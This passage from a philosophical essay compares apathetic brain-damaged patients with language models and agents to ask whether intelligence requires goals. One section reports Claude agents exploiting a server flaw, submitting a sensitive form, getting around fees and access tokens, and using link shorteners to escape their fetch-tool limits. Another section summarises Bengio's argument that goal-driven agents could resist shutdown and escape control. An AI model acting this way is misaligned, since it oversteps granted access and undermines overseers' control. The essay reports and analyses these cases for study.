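Some definitions of intelligence make it true by definition that intelligence implies goals. According to *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define machine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On that definition, someone who can't pursue a goal he understands is to that extent less intelligent, so no patient could be a counterexample.

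Bostrom's narrower definition allows a counterexample, because a person might plan well and still not carry out the plan. The three people whom Shallice and Burgess sent on errands fit this description best, but their fluid intelligence may have fallen even though their Wechsler IQs were good. Duncan's healthy volunteers who neglected the plus sign tended to have low fluid intelligence, which supports the claim that intelligence usually brings the ability to pursue a given end.

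Being able to achieve goals is different from having any. A locksmith can open a safe without wanting what is in it. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that intelligence requires motivation, because goal-driven action requires ranking what one perceives as good or bad for the goal. A woman working on Raven's matrices must rank the pieces by how well they complete the pattern, but she gets that criterion from the examiner's instruction and can forget it when the test ends. The argument supports the claim that pursuing a goal requires such ranking, but it doesn't show that she must care about anything for its own sake.

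### Intelligence acquired before the damage

Every patient in these studies grew up wanting things. The professor had read for pleasure for years before his strokes at 60. Perhaps nobody can become intelligent without goals, even if an intelligent person can later lose them.

There are good reasons to take this objection seriously. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that natural selection gave animals internal standards of good and bad, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, which rule out many dangerous actions before the animal tries them. He adds that a mind without values would face the frame problem, with too many possibilities to consider and no way to tell which were relevant. For example, a child who wants biscuits learns how to reach and open the tin, but a child who wanted nothing would have no reason to attend to the tin more than to the wallpaper. On Schroeder's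 account, the connection is even closer, because a creature without desires could not learn from reward at all.

Acquiring an ability and keeping it can have different requirements. A woman may learn the piano because she loves it and still play well after she stops loving it. Similarly, a patient who had lost all caring but kept his intelligence would refute the claim that intelligence and caring must always exist together, even if he had cared about things as a child. His case would not be evidence for or against the claim that intelligence can only develop in someone who cares.

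A patient who learned difficult new skills after the damage without caring about anything would weaken the developmental claim too. The salesman with thalamic strokes regained his memory and abstract reasoning over 12 months while his inertia stayed the same, which shows that recovery does not require drive. But he was regaining old abilities, and nobody established that he had stopped caring. The professor's failure to work out the card-sorting rule would be evidence for the developmental claim if it reflects trouble with learning.

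The answer also depends on the definition of intelligence. François Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring skills, a definition *Intelligence as Useful Structure* also reports. By that standard, a patient who can still do everything he learned before his stroke but can't learn anything new has lost much of his intelligence. A claim about acquiring skills is then a claim about intelligence itself, and the patient's retained knowledge doesn't refute it.

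### The examiner's goal

A patient who completes a pattern puzzle is trying to find the missing piece, so he has a goal while he works on it, even if the examiner gave it to him. No test can therefore show someone being intelligent without any goal.

This objection is right about what tests can observe, but it proves less than it seems to. The claim about pursuit requires a person to work towards a goal temporarily, which doesn't imply that they care about the result. Patients with auto-activation deficit typically stop when the prompting stops, which suggests that the goal was never their own. Someone with akinetic mutism can also answer a ringing telephone, but it seems too much to infer that he ultimately cares about answering telephones.

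The patient may borrow the examiner's goal because he wants to please her or to be left in peace, and either could be a final goal. The patients in the grip experiment squeezed even though the amount of money at stake made no difference, perhaps because they wanted to cooperate. To test for such motives, an examiner could tell the patient halfway through a puzzle that she no longer needs the answer, or that someone else will finish it. A person who enjoys puzzles might carry on, and one who wanted to please her might look for another way to help. If the patient stopped without relief or disappointment, there would be little reason to think he had a deeper goal, though a very weak wish to please could still escape notice.

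People keep their intelligence when they are not using it. A chess champion is still good at chess while she sleeps. But she isn't an example of intelligence without goals, because on Pineda-Oliva's account her desires also persist as dispositions. A real counterexample would have to be someone who kept the ability to reason but had lost the dispositions to value things.

### Intelligence outside the test room

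Even good test scores may not reflect all the abilities that daily life requires. Raven's matrices supply a problem and a set of possible answers, whereas at home a person has to notice that the boiler is making an odd noise, decide that it matters and work out whom to call. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) points to human projects that last for decades, such as planning for retirement, and describes whether general intelligence needs internally generated goals as one of the most contested questions in its field. If intelligence includes finding problems as well as solving them, a man who sits in a chair all day after brain damage has lost part of his intelligence.

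The objection has some force. LD reasoned normally but needed help to plan anything complicated. De Witte and colleagues' patient did very well on the matrices but failed when she had to think of the rules herself. Scores on the Hotel task, which is closer to everyday work, were only weakly related to fluid intelligence. These results are reasons to be careful about calling a patient's intelligence "intact".

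But if not starting things counts as a lack of intelligence by definition, then intelligent beings start things by definition, and observing patients can't test the claim. A fairer test would separate noticing a problem from acting on it. Someone could sit with Ruth in her kitchen, where a tap is dripping and the milk is a week out of date, and ask only "What are you thinking?" every few minutes. If she mentioned the tap and the milk and explained sensibly what to do about each, she would have shown practical intelligence without getting up. If she noticed nothing until someone pointed to the tap, her good score on the matrices would have overstated how much of her intelligence survived.

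## AI systems that answer prompts but start nothing

A chatbot that nobody is using does even less than Ruth does in her armchair. When someone types a question, it may solve a problem that would take an expert a day, and then it does nothing until the next message arrives. If solving such problems counts as intelligence, chatbots are at least as clear a counterexample as the patients to the claim that an intelligent being must act without prompting. Their inactivity between messages is little evidence either way about whether they have goals.

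### What happens between prompts

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a mathematical function containing billions of numbers that its developers set by training it, mostly on text. It takes a piece of text and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. After "The roses need cutting", for example, it might give "back" a probability of 90%. A separate program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the result. The process ends when the program picks a marker that means the answer is complete.

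Between answers, the model's parameters stay in storage and it computes nothing, and it can't start itself. This inactivity is more complete than any patient's. People with auto-activation deficit act and think almost only when prompted, but their brains are still active, and some of them count ceiling tiles or dream.

Once a model has a prompt, it is better at continuing than many of these patients. The man who sank in his swimming pool stopped swimming after a few strokes, whereas a model normally continues to the end of its answer because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

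### A program that keeps prompting

Developers can keep a model working for much longer by putting it in a loop:

1. Send the model a task and a list of tools it can use, such as a web browser.
2. If its answer contains a request to use a tool, run the tool.
3. Add the result to the text and send everything back to the model.
4. Repeat until an answer contains no more requests.

The result is an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The loop can be a few lines of code, and it does not change the numbers in the model. Agents can run for hours and sometimes around the clock, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026).

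A timer can send the first message instead of a person. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session in which the software sent the model an automatic message, with no task in it, once the user had been away for 30 minutes. The agent chose its own jobs from routines that its developers had built in. Its policy allowed inspections, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance but ruled out payments and publishing.

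The loop prompts the model repeatedly, as a carer might prompt someone with auto-activation deficit. The salesman with thalamic strokes got dressed when someone urged him to, then went back to bed. If a carer had asked him "What next?" every minute, he might have got through a morning's work. But carers usually have to supply the next step too ("Now put your shirt on"), whereas the loop only returns the result of the last step, and the model generates the next one.

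| | Patient with auto-activation deficit | Model without a loop | Model in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | Awake, with few spontaneous actions and sometimes no reported thoughts | No computation | No rest while the program runs |
| After a prompt | A correct answer or action, often brief | A complete answer | Many steps towards the task |
| Without another prompt from a person | Activity often stops | Activity stops when the answer ends | Activity continues, often for hours |
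| Stable preferences | Largely unknown, because researchers measured effort for money and not repeated choices | Measurable with forced choices, though researchers dispute what the results mean | The same as without a loop, plus whatever goal the task supplies |

Whether an agent acts without prompting depends on what we count as part of it. The model needs a new prompt for every step, but if we include the loop that supplies those prompts, one message can start a whole night of work. It seems reasonable to include the loop, because we treat the signals that a healthy person's basal ganglia send back to her frontal cortex as part of her own activity, not as outside prompts. On that view, the model lacks initiative, but the agent built from it may have some, particularly if the system also includes a timer.

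### Working around an obstacle

Small obstacles stopped patient KD from setting up his music system. Some AI agents have the opposite problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models, acting on real websites and servers, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form that they should not have. When a fee or an access token blocked access to some data, they found a way around it. They also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their web-fetching tool.

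Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. The cases therefore show what these agents can do, but not how often they do it. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools work reliably.

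An agent that runs into a fee and looks for another way to get the data is pursuing a goal, at least in the sense that the patients sent on errands were. It adjusts its actions to reach an outcome, and does so better than they did. But the goal may come entirely from the task. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of more serious incidents during cybersecurity exercises. The models never turned from the assigned exercise to another aim, and in some cases they tried to stop. Their goal looks more like one taken from the prompt than one of their own.

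Researchers could test whether an AI agent has a goal of its own by cancelling its task halfway through, as an examiner might with a patient working on a puzzle. They would leave the loop that prompts the agent running. If the agent dropped the task, the goal had probably come only from its instructions. If it carried on, the result would be harder to interpret, because a long record of work on one problem makes more work on that problem a likely continuation of the text.

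### Do models have consistent preferences?

Researchers have also looked for goal content by asking models to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

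They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ², which allows for answers that change from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x is one unit better on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When one set of utilities predicts most of a model's choices, the choices are consistent with a single ranking.

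The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled trios of outcomes formed a cycle. Healthy people's choices formed cycles more often in Yu and colleagues' experiment, but their options were similar in value, so the comparison does not show that models are more consistent than people.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from activity inside the models. As with the value signals in monkeys' brains, this doesn't show that the choices depend on that activity.

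They concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". This conclusion calls for caution because their method relies mainly on stated preferences. A model that always answers "A" when A is the end of a war has ranked two sentences, but its answer has no consequences and requires no sacrifice. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which the apparent coherence of models' values depended strongly on how researchers asked about them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from models' choices with uncertain outcomes described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

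### One ranking or several

A more technical objection is that a single ranking doesn't fit the choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven smaller models repeated choices of four kinds. The models had to pick the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two cities and the longer-lived of two isotopes. If the choices come from one ranking plus random noise, then whenever a model usually prefers A to B and B to C,

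P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C).

A model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time must pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. One model usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

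Chawla and colleagues suggest that these models contain several internally consistent rankings, and that a different one may determine each choice. If so, the models resemble the patients with ventromedial damage, whose preferences seemed coherent at each moment but seemed to change between trials. The test those patients passed is weaker than the rule above because it allows rankings to change. If the model picked A over C only 50% of the time, it would break the rule but pass the patients' test, since 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.9, which is below 1.

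However, several rankings do not necessarily mean several sets of values. It took almost five rankings to explain one model's answers about which city was larger. City populations are a matter of fact, so the extra rankings presumably reflect patchy knowledge, and something similar could explain part of the inconsistency about jokes and car crashes. For one of the larger models, a single ranking was enough to explain the answers about car crashes, but the answers about jokes took about three. The car crash result is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that consistency increases with size.

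### Preferences that do not motivate

Even perfectly consistent choices would not show whether a preferred outcome moves the model to act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with an experiment much like the one in which patients squeezed a grip for money. They first measured the preferences of seven models using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of the choices they had set aside for checking.

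The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt included a sponsor's offer to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, this was an outcome the model had ranked highly, such as saving lives in a country it favoured, and in the other it was one the model had ranked low. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of writing without seeing the sponsor's offer.

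| What differed between the prompts | Version expected to do better | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high or low | High | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well, or none | Strong appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | World-class | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | No outcome | 59.5% |

A result of 50% means no difference. The models did better work when the prompt told them to, but the chance of a preferred outcome had no measurable effect. Similarly, patients with auto-activation deficit adjusted their grip when instructed but squeezed no harder for larger sums of money.

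The parallel is close, but as with the patients, it is uncertain whether the models value the outcomes. The skin responses of Schmidt and colleagues' patients were some evidence that they still valued money, whereas the only evidence for the models is their choices. The models may rank outcomes without the ranking affecting their work, as with Ruth, or the ranking may be just a habit of answering one type of question, with nothing behind it that could motivate anything.

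A third possibility is that the imaginary sponsor had no influence because the models had little reason to treat the promise as real. The models wrote worse when success would pay for something harmful, which is some evidence against this. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so a harmful prompt might reduce quality without any weighing of consequences. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Measured preferences therefore seem to influence some decisions, even if they do not affect effort.

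### Agents with no task

The test proposed earlier for distinguishing Ruth from Paul includes a prompt without a goal: "You can do whatever you like in here." In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models almost the same prompt: "You have no external task and can do what you want." A loop returned each final answer to the model as a private note at the start of the next cycle. The agents could save memories and message a human operator, but they couldn't act on anything else. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

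None of the 18 agents sat idle. Szeider sorted what they did into three patterns.

| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent read about how ants find routes and invented an algorithm with a "negative pheromone" that marks paths to avoid. It wrote a program to test the algorithm, then found four bugs in its own code. The Opus agents turned to paradoxes about identity. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session.

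These agents did far more than a patient with auto-activation deficit probably would after the same prompt. The differences between models also suggest that each has some tendencies of its own in open-ended situations, which is weak evidence of goal content.

It is much weaker evidence that the activity was spontaneous. The prompt also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and included the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore." Every cycle began with the same instruction, and an agent that did nothing would have been disobeying it. A better test would make doing nothing equally acceptable and vary the prompt's wording to see whether Opus still philosophised. Three runs per model are also very few, and Szeider set most of the models to produce little random variation, which could make their runs look alike. Low variation can't be the whole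 explanation, because Grok 4 had the lowest setting and behaved differently in each run.

Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and biases rather than self-awareness. Asking the models about their inner lives did not help explain the behaviour. When each model rated the 18 records for signs of experience on a ten-point scale, the same record could get a 1 from one model and a 9 from another. Researchers therefore still lack an equivalent of the pupil response, which would show how much an outcome matters to a model without relying on what it writes.

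### The proposal to remove goals as well

Some researchers want to build AI that would be more like Paul than Ruth. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that highly capable agents could escape human control, mainly because almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and gain influence. An agent can't achieve its goal if it is switched off. Developers also don't know how to specify goals precisely enough to rule out harmful ways of reaching them. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without trying to bring anything about.

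The system would have two parts. A world model would generate possible explanations of the data and weigh them by how well they fit and how simple they are. An inference machine would then take a question and a possible answer, and calculate the probability that the answer is correct. If someone asked whether a new drug would damage the liver, the system would average over all the plausible explanations instead of relying on one.

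Waiting for a question is only a small part of this design. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions a system can take) and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. They would keep intelligence, limit affordances to reporting probabilities and remove goal-directedness. The system would also have no lasting memory of a purpose and no built-in awareness of its own situation.

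Removing only initiative would not be enough to make an AI safe, because a system that only answers prompts can still influence the world through its answers. For example, an AI that prefers one party to win an election could respond to a request for a forecast with a misleading figure that discourages the other party's voters. The Scientist AI's training would aim at a single correct probability for each question, so it would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. For extra safety, users could ask it what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

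Someone could easily turn a good predictor into an agent by asking it which action would most probably achieve a goal, carrying out that action, reporting the result and asking again. The same loop turns a chatbot into an agent, and the question supplies the goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that it could happen by accident. They make a similar point about language models trained only to predict human text. Such a model has no goals of its own on their definition, but if a prompt describes a person with a goal, the model will produce the words that person would probably write.

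They propose using a second copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would block a question or an answer if the probability of harm was too high. They add that technical measures cannot be enough without laws and international agreements. This seems right, because people can switch a guardrail off, and companies have strong commercial reasons to sell agents that get work done. The design would still have an advantage if it worked. An agent built on a predictor without preferences would have its goal written in the program, where an inspector could read it, and that goal would not compete with hidden goals from training. But an accurate answer to "What would achieve this goal?" might include avoiding shutdown, so a visible goal could be dangerous too.

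In practice, a network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and its errors might allow something like a preference to arise. Bengio and colleagues plan to reduce this risk but don't claim to have eliminated it. If they succeeded, the Scientist AI would be a better counterexample than any patient to the claim that an intelligent being must care about something, because its builders would have designed it to have no preferences from the start.

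### Stillness from damage and stillness by design

A patient's inertia is weak evidence that he has lost his goals, and a model's inertia is even weaker evidence that it has none. The brain circuits that turn value into action lie close to those that represent value, so an injury that stops a person from starting things may also make him care less, as seems to have happened to the retired police officer. An idle model has no such injury and does nothing because nobody is running it, whether it has strong preferences or none.

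KD's response to levodopa left open whether he had wanted music all along. Running a model in a loop is easier to interpret because the loop changes nothing inside the model. If an agent shows a preference that neither its task nor its prompt can explain, the disposition must already have been in the model while it was idle. On the theory that a desire is a disposition to act, the loop would count as an ordinary trigger, like Ruth's husband handing her the shears.

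It is hard to rule out the prompt as the source of a model's preferences. Ruth's husband can remind her of the roses, but he can't make her care about model trains by rewording his request. A prompt can do something close to this to a language model. When Mazeika and colleagues used a single model to simulate the preferences of more than 30 political figures, it produced a different set of utilities for each. If researchers measure preferences without assigning a character, the results may reflect the model's own preferences or those of the character it produces by default.
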